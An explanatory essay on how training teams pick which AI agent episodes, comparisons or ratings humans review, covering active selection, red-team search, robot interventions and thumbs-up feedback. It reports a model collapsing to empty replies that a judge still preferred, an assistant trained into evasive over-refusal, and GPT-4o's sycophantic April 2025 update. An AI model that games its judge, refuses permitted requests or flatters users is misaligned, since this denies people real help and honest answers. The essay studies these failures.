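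A judge can prefer a trained model even after that model has collapsed, as Gemma-2B did in one case under the Beaver judge. Its average response length fell from 206 characters to zero, and after 500 steps all 16 sampled responses were empty. The judge still preferred the trained model more than 70% of the time, presumably because an empty response is harmless. A different selection rule might have changed how soon the model learned to give empty responses, but it could not have changed the judge's preference for them.

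The trigger was also slow. Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. The extra three minutes matter little if a person spends five minutes on each transcript, but when labels cost little, the cost of computing can determine whether the trigger is worth using. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training an Atari agent cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. A trigger that doubled the computing bill would have added $25, so it would have had to save about 70% of the labels to pay for itself.

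Oh and colleagues tested only one trigger and left open whether much larger models would behave the same way. Their result is therefore strong evidence against using that trigger in ordinary chat training, but weaker evidence against triggers in general.

### Experiments in which selection helped

In the *CoAct* experiments, which used problems with checkable answers, triggers usually did better than random selection. Two models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-4B, were trained for four rounds on school mathematics, competition mathematics or physics. In each round, GPT-5 labeled 300 pairs of responses and had the correct answers to work from. The pairs were chosen either at random or by one of three simple triggers: the entropy of the model's responses, its uncertainty about which of two responses was better, or a combination of both. The table gives the percentage of test questions that each model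 answered correctly.

| Model and subject | Before training | Random | Combined trigger | Full *CoAct* method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, school mathematics | 23.5 | 34.6 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| Llama3-8B, competition mathematics | 4.6 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Llama3-8B, physics | 7.7 | 9.6 | 14.9 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | 88.4 | 93.6 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
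| Qwen3-4B, physics | 35.9 | 44.1 | 52.5 | 54.0 |

The combined trigger beat random selection in five of the six cases, by five to eight points in three of them. The full method did better still, but it also trains the model on its own most common answers where its responses largely agree, and on new questions the model writes. For Llama3-8B on school mathematics, the full method beat random selection by 9.0 points, while its selection rule alone gained only 1.8. Selection alone gained 3.9 of the full method's 6.4 points on physics, and nothing on competition mathematics.

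Part of the selection rule targets errors that a model makes consistently, which a trigger based on uncertainty would miss. The model writes eight responses to each question. Among the questions where most responses agree, the method picks those whose internal representations in the model are farthest from those of questions that GPT-5 has confirmed the model can solve. In the last round, Llama3-8B's answers were wrong on about 83% of the school mathematics questions picked this way. The share was 70% when picking the questions with the least agreement from the same group, and much lower when picking at random. However, Llama3-8B made many mistakes, and a stronger agent would make fewer for the rule to find.

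Lightman and colleagues (2023) had already looked for confident mistakes in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which trained a reward model to judge each step of a mathematical solution. They deliberately showed labelers solutions that the current reward model rated highly but whose final answers were wrong. Each of these solutions reveals an error in the reward model. The method requires a program that can recognize a wrong final answer before anyone reviews it. This is possible for math problems with known answers and for some coding tasks with tests, but usually not for requests for advice.

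The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), in which Gemma language models trained with fewer than 20,000 labels matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. The system chooses which comparisons to request by estimating how uncertain its reward model is. It also updates both the reward model and the language model as labels arrive, and adds a small positive amount to every reward signal. The RLHF baseline was offline, so it did not collect new labels as the policy changed. Because of these other differences, selection may account for only part of the tenfold saving. Asghari and colleagues also expect one million labels in their system to match one billion in offline RLHF, but this extrapolates to more than 50 times as many labels as the tenfold result required.

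Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, studied selection in a simpler form. Their agents learned from recorded data without rewards, and a selection rule chose the states, or situations, where the reward would be revealed. Every other reward counted as zero. One rule drew states in proportion to how often they occurred in the data, much as random review of episodes would. A "uniform" rule gave every distinct state the same chance, however rare it was. A "guided" rule started with common states and gradually moved toward states that led to promising ones.

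No rule did best in every environment. In a world of two rooms joined by a narrow passage, with labels for 30% of the states, agents earned an average of 0.5 out of 1 under the uniform rule and 0.1 under the other two. The recorded data rarely included the passage, so rules that followed the data rarely labeled it. On a walk beside a cliff, with the same share of labels, the uniform rule had an average return of -1,275, far worse than the -463 from drawing common states or the -93 from drawing states visited by the latest version of the policy.

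Chaudhari and colleagues also searched for the best states to label. Testing every way to label 25 of 50 states would require training and evaluating about $10^{14}$ policies. Repeatedly adding the state that improves the policy most requires at most 1,250 and often came close to the best result. This search requires knowing each policy's true performance, which is usually what reviewers are trying to find out.

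### Why the results conflict

One likely reason is that some random pools already contain plenty of useful examples. If a share $u$ of random pairs would teach the agent something, even a perfect trigger can multiply the number of useful labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{u}$$

The best trigger can only double the number of useful labels if half of the pairs are useful, but it could multiply that number by 50 if 2% are. Oh and colleagues argue that responses from the current policy are already an informative pool, in which case selection would help little. Selection can help more in the two-room world, because the agent needs information about a place that its data rarely includes.

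The choice of method also seems to matter more when the model has more left to learn about a subject. In the *CoAct* experiments, Qwen3-4B started at 88% on school mathematics, and after four rounds its scores under the five methods were within 1.3 points of each other. On physics, where it started at 36%, the scores differed by up to 9.8 points. Since this was the same model, its overall capability alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. But room for improvement doesn't explain every result. On competition mathematics, Qwen3-4B started at 69% and still had much to learn, yet random selection beat all three simple triggers.

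Triggers also differ in whether they select prompts, pairs of responses or both, and in which pairs they prefer. The trigger that Oh and colleagues tested looked for pairs with a large gap in implied reward. The theory of Zhao and Jun favors pairs whose order is still in doubt. They illustrate the potential saving with $d$ unrelated comparisons, all with a reward gap of 1 except one with a small gap $\epsilon$. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, a method that reduces uncertainty evenly everywhere needs about

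$$\frac{d}{\epsilon^2}$$

labels to get every comparison right, while a method that stops asking once an answer is clear needs about

$$d+\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}$$

With 100 comparisons and a small gap of 0.1, the first method needs 10,000 labels and the second needs 200. Random selection also spreads its labels evenly, so it should need roughly as many as the first method. A trigger that prefers large gaps would be slow to reach the close comparison.

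The physics results in *CoAct* fit this argument. Choosing pairs whose order was uncertain gained 4.9 points over random selection for Llama3-8B and 7.1 for Qwen3-4B, while choosing by entropy gained 0.5 and 3.7. On competition mathematics, however, choosing uncertain pairs did slightly worse than random selection for both models. Close comparisons help only if the judge gets them right. GPT-5 judged about as well without reference answers as with them, so these problems were probably easy enough for it. People comparing two nearly equal essays may disagree much more.

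A rule for choosing what humans review can improve the reward model without improving the agent. Zhao and Jun report more accurate reward models than existing methods produce, but they leave open how much this improves the trained policy. The improvement may be small, since Malik and colleagues found that reward models with quite different benchmark scores gave similarly good policies. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a pipeline for comparing rules that pair responses, tests both the reward model and the language model trained on the resulting data.

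### Failures that average scores hide

Most of these experiments report one average per task, such as a game score, a win rate or the share of correct answers. The selection rule with the best average may not be the best one for eliminating a rare but serious failure.

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks, of which 9,900 are ordinary edits and 100 involve deleting files. It succeeds on 90% of the edits and 50% of the deletions. Training on randomly selected episodes improves only the edits, to 91%, while training on triggered episodes improves only the deletions, to 100%.

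| Selection rule | Successful edits, of 9,900 | Successful deletions, of 100 | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9,009 | 50 | 90.6% |
| Triggered | 8,910 | 100 | 90.1% |

Random selection has the better average, but it leaves 50 failed deletions, any of which might destroy someone's work. If an experiment reported only overall success, random selection would look like the better choice. Triggered review could also look better on average if it fixed common, ambiguous cases, even though the agent might keep confidently making a rare mistake.

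Chaudhari and colleagues come closest to measuring this, because they examined which states the best selections contained. These selections included states on or near the best route, but also traps and other penalties, even when few labels were available. In their setup, an unlabeled penalty counts as zero, so the agent has no reason to avoid it. A reward model might generalize from a labeled trap to a similar unlabeled one, so the result applies to RLHF only by analogy.

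A team can compare selection rules on specific failures by listing the behaviors it cares about before training and scoring each one separately afterward. In the example, the team could test each trained agent on 20 new deletion tasks. The agent trained on random episodes would fail about ten, and the other agent would fail none.

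## Letting reviewers choose what to judge

People who work with an agent soon have ideas about where it fails, and they can use those ideas to choose what to review. A reviewer may search the log for transcripts that mention refunds or deleted files and open the ones that look bad. Red teamers create the episodes themselves by steering a conversation toward a weakness they suspect. A supervisor watching a robot or a coding agent can step in when it is about to make a mistake.

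Reviewers who choose which episodes to judge can find failures that an automatic trigger would miss. But the training data then reflects what they thought to look for, and nobody knows how likely each episode was to be included.

### Searching for rare failures

The case for searching is strongest when failures are very rare. In *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (2009), a working paper that became *Why label when you can search?* (2010), Attenberg and Provost studied classifiers that keep advertisements off objectionable web pages. Depending on the category, between one in 10,000 and one in 10 million pages is objectionable, so random review would find few of them.

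They compared several ways of getting training examples, including choosing pages at random, picking the pages the classifier was least sure about, and having people search for examples of each class. Search produced much better classifiers on all six text collections. When they made only one page in 10,000 belong to the rare class, neither random choice nor picking uncertain pages reliably found even one rare page in 10,000 tries.

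Uncertainty-based selection failed because the rare class came in clusters. A classifier with no training examples from a cluster classified its pages as ordinary with high confidence, so they weren't selected for review. On a collection of newsgroup posts, the method improved the classifier quickly and then stalled. The classifier improved again only after many uninformative posts had been labeled.

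Finding an example usually takes longer than labeling one. On the newsgroup posts, searching and uncertainty sampling gave equal value for money when a search cost about eight times as much as a label. In practice, Attenberg and Provost could get several hundred rare pages at about twice the cost of labeling. They also tried searching until it brought little further improvement, then switching to uncertainty sampling. At the break-even price, this did better than either method alone.

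However, these experiments used a program to simulate the search. It drew half of the examples at random from the known rare pages and half from the rest, so every rare page had the same chance of being drawn. A real searcher finds the hate speech that they can think of words for. The experiments therefore show how valuable rare examples are, but not how well people find them.

### Paying people for confident mistakes

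Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, tested real people searching for a classifier's mistakes. In their example, 0.1% of pages contain hate speech and a classifier correctly labels 95% of both hateful and harmless pages. People would have to inspect about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it passed, and along the way they would find about 1,000 harmless pages that it wrongly flagged.

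The team paid online workers to submit web addresses that the classifier would misjudge, and trusted judges checked the submissions. In the first version, workers waited up to a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded. The team then showed them the classifier's verdict immediately, and they looked for easy errors, which were harmless pages that the classifier flagged. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final version had separate tasks for the two kinds of error and paid up to 50 cents for each mistake, in proportion to the classifier's confidence.

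For comparison, people also inspected pages drawn at random in equal numbers from each level of the classifier's confidence.

| Classifier | Errors among inspected pages | Errors among workers' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | more than 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

The two methods differed more in the kind of errors they found than in the number. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless, while in most errors from the comparison sample it was only narrowly wrong. The workers' errors also followed a pattern, because a new classifier could learn to tell the wrongly passed pages from the wrongly flagged ones. But a classifier trained on either method's errors did poorly on the other's, so a team that wants to find both kinds of error needs both methods.

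These percentages overstate how efficient the workers were. The workers saw the classifier's output before submitting and could drop a page it had classified correctly, so the figures leave out those failed attempts. A team that wants to compare searching with sampling should count the errors found per hour of work.

### What models learn from trick questions

Finding a model's errors doesn't necessarily produce good training data. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in a randomized study, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They showed workers the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article and asked for five questions that the passage answers. They randomly assigned workers either to just write questions or to try to fool one of two language models, BERT or ELECTRA. Everyone earned 75 cents per passage, and those trying to fool a model earned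 another 15 cents each time they succeeded. In all, 741 people wrote questions.

The team built three training sets of about 11,300 questions from the BERT group and the ordinary group. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT, the second was a random sample of all the questions people wrote while trying to fool it, and the third contained ordinary questions. The table shows how often RoBERTa, another language model of the time, gave exactly the right answer after training on each set. The first three tests in the table are also adversarial.

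| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on all attempts to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| Questions written to fool BERT | 30.2% | 31.3% | 20.0% |
| DROP | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| NewsQA | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| SearchQA | 15.3% | 17.0% | 24.9% |
| TriviaQA | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

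Training on trick questions made the model better at other trick questions but worse at most other kinds. The losses were larger for BERT. On nine of 12 outside datasets, it did significantly better when trained on ordinary questions instead of trick questions, and on six of those nine the difference was more than ten points.

The likely reason is that workers learned what the model was good at and stopped asking about it. In test sets of equal size, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with only 50 questions that had fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at dates, so such questions rarely earned a bonus. Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT removed still more of the ordinary material, which may be why the first training set usually gave worse results than the second.

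When the team added each set to 23,100 existing questions, the second set still gave RoBERTa an advantage on questions written to fool it, which stayed at 8.5 points. Its disadvantage shrank from 3.7 points to 1.3 on TriviaQA and from 7.9 to 5.4 on SearchQA. These models are small and old, and they learned from correct answers instead of preferences, so the numbers won't apply to a current agent. The shift in what people ask probably will still occur, because it comes from the incentive, not the model.

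### How Anthropic's assistant became evasive

The best-documented side effect in a language model comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic. Workers chatted with a model that offered two replies at every turn, and the conversation continued from the one they picked. In helpfulness conversations, workers asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In red-teaming conversations, they tried to draw out harmful behavior and picked the more harmful reply. The dataset holds about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons.

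Earlier in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they would recommend therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. A model can score very well on harmful requests just by recognizing them and saying that it can't answer, which is easier to learn than being helpful.

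They wanted the model to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". Their data contained almost no examples of this after the first turn. The data showed the model what to avoid, but not what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like.

Continuing the conversation from the more harmful reply caused this more than the label did. A worker who marks reply A as more harmful also marks reply B as less harmful, so a single comparison carries the same information either way. But the conversation then continues from A. Suppose each reply independently has a 20% chance of being thoughtful. The worse of two replies is thoughtful only when both are, which happens 4% of the time, while the better one is thoughtful 36% of the time. After three turns, about one conversation in 21 would consist entirely of thoughtful replies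 if workers always continued from the better reply, and about one in 15,600 if they always continued from the worse. In practice, a model that has just given a harmful reply is probably more likely to give another, which would widen the gap.

The red-teaming data was also outdated, since all but about 2,000 of its comparisons came from the project's first model and none came from models trained with RLHF. As the policy moved toward canned refusals, workers therefore had no chance to compare those refusals with better responses.

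As a partial fix, the team used a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They also planned to have red teamers pick the best reply, although early trials of a similar instruction had caused errors because workers found it confusing to provoke harmful replies while choosing the least harmful one.

Later that year, many of the same researchers gave a somewhat different explanation in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). They wrote that workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. This is a problem with the question reviewers were asked, whereas the missing examples are a problem of selection. The two explanations are compatible, since reviewers will readily prefer a refusal if asked only which reply does less harm, and will keep preferring it if the data contains nothing better. No experiment has separated the two effects.

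In the new method, people's red-teaming conversations still supplied many of the harmful prompts, but an AI model now judged the replies, using a short list of written principles. It made about 183,000 harmlessness comparisons, one per prompt, while people still labeled helpfulness. Before this stage, the assistant had also learned from its own critiques and revisions of harmful replies. The resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive", though too much training made it prone to telling users that they were valued and cared for.

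The researchers also changed the test instructions, telling workers who compared finished models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Under this rule, the harmlessness score of the older kind of assistant fell late in training, probably because the assistant was becoming more evasive. Under the earlier instructions, the same behavior would likely have raised its score. Because so much changed at once, the results do not show which change fixed the evasiveness.

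### Interrupting a robot or waiting for it to ask

In robotics, the person who steps in usually takes the controls, and the robot learns by imitating what the person does. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, says that letting people take control and having robots request help differ in coverage, safety and the expert effort they require. In HG-DAgger, a 2019 method, a person watches throughout and takes over at will. The reviewer therefore chooses when to step in, whereas a robot that asks for help uses a trigger.

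In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a robot asks for human help when a state is novel or risky. A state counts as novel if several copies of the policy disagree about what to do, and as risky if a separate network estimates a low chance of finishing the task. The risk test covers familiar but delicate moments, such as fitting a ring over a peg. The user sets a budget, here 1% of time steps, and the program sets both thresholds to match.

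Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, let the robot learn when a person would step in. Their method, AIM, starts with two runs in which an expert interrupts at will. It then trains a network to give low scores to the expert's actions and high scores to the robot's own actions where they differ clearly from the expert's. The robot asks for help when its current score is in roughly the top 5% of scores from its past steps. In one driving example, a trigger based on disagreement did not react when a car ahead turned suddenly, although an expert would have stepped in.

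The table shows how often each robot succeeded without help after training.

| Task | HG-DAgger: person interrupts | ThriftyDAgger: robot asks if novel or risky | AIM: robot predicts interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring on a peg, simulated | 57 of 100 | 73 of 100 | not tested |
| Routing a cable, real robot | 10 of 15 | 12 of 15 | not tested |
| Driving, simulated | 61% | 58% | 82% |
| Moving through four rooms, simulated | 20% | 42% | 63% |

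With 15 trials each, the cable results are too close to show which method is better. On the ring task, ThriftyDAgger's lead is larger than chance in the test trials would easily explain, but its robot also had more human actions to learn from. The person supplied 43.6 actions per successful training episode, compared with 20.3 under HG-DAgger, despite stepping in less often (0.88 times instead of 1.49).

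Which method takes less effort depends on what counts as effort. Hoque and colleagues count the person's actions plus a fixed cost $L$, in time steps, for each switch to human control and back. The two methods are then equally demanding when

$$0.88L+43.6=1.49L+20.3$$

which gives $L\approx 38$. If switching costs less than that, HG-DAgger looks cheaper. But this leaves out the time spent watching, and under HG-DAgger the person has to watch all of the roughly 117 steps in an episode.

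Having to watch the robots matters more when one person supervises several. In a study where ten participants each supervised three simulated robots, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger. Participants stepped in 7.9 times with ThriftyDAgger and 10.6 times with HG-DAgger. With ThriftyDAgger, they also played a memory game between requests.

Cai and colleagues count every step the expert watches. With a budget of 2,000 such steps in the driving task, HG-DAgger collected only about 900 expert actions, while ThriftyDAgger collected 2,000 and AIM 1,900. HG-DAgger still did about as well as ThriftyDAgger, which suggests that its expert chose useful moments to intervene. A large reservation about AIM's results is that the experts were trained neural networks, which never tired or looked away. A robot that learns from a real person's interruptions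 may also learn to overlook whatever that person overlooked.

### When nobody interrupts

A supervisor who doesn't step in may not have approved of the agent's behavior. As with a trainer's silence, the meaning depends on the person's habits, but it also depends on whether they were watching and could have acted in time.

Suppose 5% of episodes contain a serious mistake. A supervisor who watches one robot closely and stops 90% of its mistakes leaves a mistake in about 0.5% of the uninterrupted episodes. If the same supervisor divides their time among three robots, they see each one a third of the time and stop only 30% of its mistakes. The rate among uninterrupted episodes is then

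$$\frac{0.05\times 0.7}{0.05\times 0.7+0.95}\approx 3.6\%$$

or about seven times as high. Training on these episodes as if someone had approved them would teach the robot some of the mistakes.

HG-DAgger avoids the problem by imitating only what the person did, but it therefore learns nothing from the steps that went well. AIM gives the robot's own steps no fixed label, but the network's scores spread backward in time, so a step that leads to an interruption scores lower than one that doesn't. Sirius, another method that *Physical AI* describes, weights each recorded action in training based on the history of interventions. Either approach makes more sense than approving everything up to the moment of takeover, since the steps just before it may well have caused the trouble.

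After an interruption, it is also impossible to know whether the robot would have recovered by itself or failed badly. With a person ready to take over, the robot trained with HG-DAgger placed the ring in all 20 trials, but alone it succeeded in only 57 of 100. A team that measures success only under supervision would badly overestimate what its agent can do unsupervised. For a coding agent, the log should at least record whether the user had the session open, and "no objection" should count as approval only when they did.

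### Keeping the benefit

A team can keep most of what reviewers find and limit the side effects by organizing the search. Each reviewer can be assigned an area, such as one tool, language or type of customer, so that they don't all search where they already suspect problems. Attenberg and colleagues did a simple version of this by setting a separate task for each of the two kinds of error. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers an existing question and asking them to edit it until the model fails. For an agent, the starting point could be a real request drawn at random, which would keep the trick cases closer to what users ask.

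Quotas can stop one kind of failure, or one person, from dominating the data. In Anthropic's project, roughly 20 prolific workers had at one point supplied about 80% of the data. There should also be a quota for good behavior. For example, a red team could continue half of its conversations from the better reply. If one person finds it confusing to both provoke the model and judge it, different people could do the two jobs.

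Reviewers should also log what they searched for, how many episodes they opened, how long the search took and what they found, even if they found nothing. If someone opened 40 transcripts with database changes and found nothing wrong, that is weak evidence that such changes usually go well. Without a log entry, nobody else would know that those transcripts had been checked.

Finally, the episodes that reviewers choose should stay separate from the random sample, and each record should have a label showing how it was selected. *Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification* found, with simulated users, that searching can give a classifier its first examples of a rare class without making it generalize worse, but makes it harder to get unbiased estimates of its performance. Attenberg and Provost warn that filtering for likely examples biases the test data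 as well as the training data, so errors that nobody looked for are missing from both.

A separate random sample also lets the team check how much the reviewers' search has covered. Suppose the sample contains 20 failures, and 14 are of kinds that reviewers had already reported. The search has then found the kinds that make up about 70% of failures, give or take 20 points, and the team can assign reviewers to look for more failures like the other six.

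## Learning from feedback that users volunteer

Many chat products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every answer. The ratings cost the developer almost nothing, and they come from people who know what they wanted when they asked. But each user decides whether to click, and that decision depends on who they are, what they were doing and how well the answer served them. Ratings are therefore missing not at random. Users also keep no record of the answers they read but didn't rate, so it is harder to reconstruct which answers they examined than it is for a red team.

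### Who rates, and when

Most users rate almost nothing. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, for nine weeks, during which they rated about 200 of 36,000 turns. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about one in 1,000 messages from the chatbot Meta AI gets a "love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, found much higher rates of feedback for BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to US adults in 2022. Perhaps many of its users had come to test it and felt that rating was part of the job. Even so, 69% of BlenderBot 3's users never rated anything.

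| Product | Type of feedback | Share of the agent's messages | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Heart | 0.1% | not reported |
| Cider Chat | Thumbs | 0.6% | 2% |
| BlenderBot 3 | Thumbs | about 4% | 19% |

Ratings also depend on the kind of conversation. Hearts on Meta AI tend to come from conversations in which people bond with the chatbot, ask for recommendations or get help with personal writing. People often use hearts to end a conversation warmly. BlenderBot 3 users rated 5.0% of the bot's messages in ordinary conversations but only 3.1% in conversations where a safety classifier flagged more than one message in 20. BlenderBot 3's ratings therefore underrepresent people who were trying to provoke the bot.

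Whether users leave a rating also depends on the outcome. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) describes users as rating when something delighted them or, far more often, when something broke. The type of button limits which of these reactions a developer sees. A heart can't record a failure, so Han and colleagues labeled every response without a heart as 0, whether the user disliked it, liked it quietly or never read it. Their reward model learned to predict hearts, and it sometimes penalized correct refusals, which rarely receive them.

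### What an approval rate leaves open

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 conversations, and users leave 100 thumbs-ups and 200 thumbs-downs. The approval rate is 33%, but the share of good conversations could be almost anything. Let $q$ be that share, $r_+$ the chance that a user rates a good conversation, and $r_-$ the chance that a user rates a bad one. If every thumb matches the true quality, the shares of all conversations that end with a thumbs-up ($u$) and a thumbs-down ($d$) are

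$$u=q\,r_+ \qquad\qquad d=(1-q)\,r_-$$

The developer knows $u$ and $d$, which gives two equations for three unknowns. Very different agents can produce the same counts:

| Good conversations | Chance of a rating if good | Chance of a rating if bad | Thumbs-ups | Thumbs-downs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 2.5% | 100 | 200 |
| 50% | 2% | 4% | 100 | 200 |
| 90% | 1.1% | 20% | 100 | 200 |

With a million conversations, the developer would know $u$ and $d$ more precisely but would still be unable to tell these agents apart.

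If the developer learns $q$ some other way, the equations show how lopsided the ratings are. With an approval rate of $a$,

$$\frac{r_-}{r_+}=\frac{q/(1-q)}{a/(1-a)}$$

Morandi and Viswanathan cite a deployed system whose raw approval rate was 34%, although a corrected estimate put its true quality at 83%. Bad conversations would then have been $4.88/0.515\approx 9.5$ times as likely as good ones to get a rating. For example, users might have rated 1% of the good conversations and 9.5% of the bad ones. The figures come from an earlier disclosure that Morandi coauthored, and the ratio is only as reliable as the 83% estimate.

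Morandi and Viswanathan then tested corrections in a simulation where they knew the truth. They took 20,000 responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that GPT-4 had scored, and counted 62.5% of them as good. They grouped the prompts by topic and dropped the roughly half of responses whose prompts fit no group. Simulated users then rated some of the rest. In each topic, bad responses were more likely than good ones to be rated, by a random factor up to a set maximum. The table shows how many percentage points each of three estimates was from the truth.

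| Maximum factor | Raw approval rate | Reweighted by topic | With prior knowledge of response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no preference) | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

(The paper's abstract gives the raw error as 25 to 43 points, but its detailed results start at 2.5.)

Reweighting by topic corrects for topics that attract more ratings, but not for dissatisfied users rating more often within a topic, so most of the error remains. The last method adds two rough assumptions, that users rate about 7% of good responses and that they are about 2.5 times as likely to rate a bad one. Its error stayed between 4 and 13 points, though it did worse than the raw approval rate when users were no more likely to rate bad responses than good ones.

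The assumptions suited this simulation, which drew the response rates for good answers from a range of 2% to 12%, with an average of exactly 7%. The simulated users also never gave a thumbs-up to a bad answer or a thumbs-down to a good one. With a maximum factor of 10, the method's 95% interval contained the true value in all 50 repetitions, but it was typically 40 points wide. An interval that wide accurately reflects the uncertainty, but it is of little use to a developer who wants to know whether an update made the agent three points worse.

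A real developer also needs a source for the assumptions. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest estimating them from the feedback dashboard by supposing that about half of all conversations are good. The ratio of thumbs-downs to thumbs-ups then equals $r_-/r_+$. For the system with 34% approval, this shortcut gives a ratio of 1.9, far from 9.5. If the ratio were used exactly, the estimated share of good conversations would always be 50%, because the shortcut assumes that share. The method allows a wide margin around these values, which reduces the problem, but the missing information about quality still has to come from outside the ratings. People could provide it by judging a random sample of conversations.

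### Separating selection from taste

The BlenderBot 3 data contains such outside judgments. Xu and colleagues sampled messages that users had liked, disliked or left unrated, had three crowd workers judge each one, and took the majority vote. Weighting these judgments by the number of messages in each group separates the effect of which messages users rated from the effect of how they rated them.

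| Messages | Judged by | Share good |
|---|---|---|
| Rated by users | The users themselves | 48% |
| Rated by users | Crowd workers | 68% |
| All | Crowd workers | 82% |

The approval rate was 34 points below the workers' estimate for all messages. Selection explains about 14 of those points, because the messages users rated were worse than average even by the workers' standard. The other 20 points come from users and workers judging the same messages differently. For example, users marked some messages as nonsensical, and workers considered 53% of those good.

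When a worker and a user disagree, either may be wrong. A worker reading the transcript may miss that an answer ignored what the user really wanted, and a user may click thumbs-down as a joke. Either way, weighting the ratings could correct only for selection, so all 20 points of disagreement would remain.

Confusing the two also distorts any estimate of who responds. By the workers' standard, users rated about 6.8% of bad messages and 3.3% of good ones, a ratio of 2.1. A developer who took the thumbs ratings as correct and put 48% and 82% into the formula above would get 4.9 instead. The ratio of 9.5 for the other deployment may be too high for the same reason.

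### What a million ratings are worth

A large number of ratings can look reassuring, but Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed how little size helps when people choose whether to respond. Suppose a share $f$ of a population responds, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the answers across the whole population. Let $\rho$ be the correlation, also across the whole population, between responding and the answer. The error of the respondents' average is then exactly

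$$\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma$$

Under random sampling, $\rho$ is tiny in a large population and averages out to zero. When people select themselves, nothing forces it to be that small. Setting the error equal to the typical error of a random sample gives the number of random answers that the data is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

Meng's example is the US presidential election of 2016. A large survey suggested a correlation of about $-0.005$ between voting for Donald Trump and saying so to the pollsters, which most researchers would call negligible. If 1% of eligible voters had answered such a survey, there would have been about 2.3 million responses, worth

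$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\frac{1}{0.005^2}\approx 400$$

random ones. In an evenly split race, the survey would have missed by about 2.5 percentage points. The usual formula for the margin of error, applied to 2.3 million answers, gives 0.06 points. The survey would have been wrong by about 40 times its stated margin, and collecting more answers in the same way would have made the margin look even better.

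Chatbot ratings can be much worse. In the BlenderBot 3 data, the correlation between whether a message is good by the crowd workers' standard and whether users rated it at all is about $-0.07$. Even if crowd workers judged all of the roughly 107,000 rated messages again, by Meng's formula the average would be only about as accurate as one from eight randomly chosen messages. An average of the users' own thumbs ratings would be less accurate still, because the formula assumes that the recorded answers are true.

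The correlation can't be calculated from the ratings alone, because they come only from users who responded. Meng could calculate it for the election because the votes were eventually counted. A developer has no such count, but can estimate the correlation from a random sample of a few hundred conversations.

Meng's result concerns averages, and ratings can still be good for finding individual failures. By the workers' standard, about 51% of the BlenderBot 3 messages with a thumbs-down were bad, compared with 18% of unrated ones. A reviewer who starts with the thumbs-down messages will find bad answers nearly three times as fast as one who starts with unrated messages. The thumbs-down is therefore a decent way to choose messages for review, even though it is a poor measure of how often the agent fails.

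### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of volunteered ratings going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the behavior was unacceptable and changed the model's system prompt. The next day it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

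In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published April 29, OpenAI blamed the episode on focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its May 2 follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model update had introduced an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

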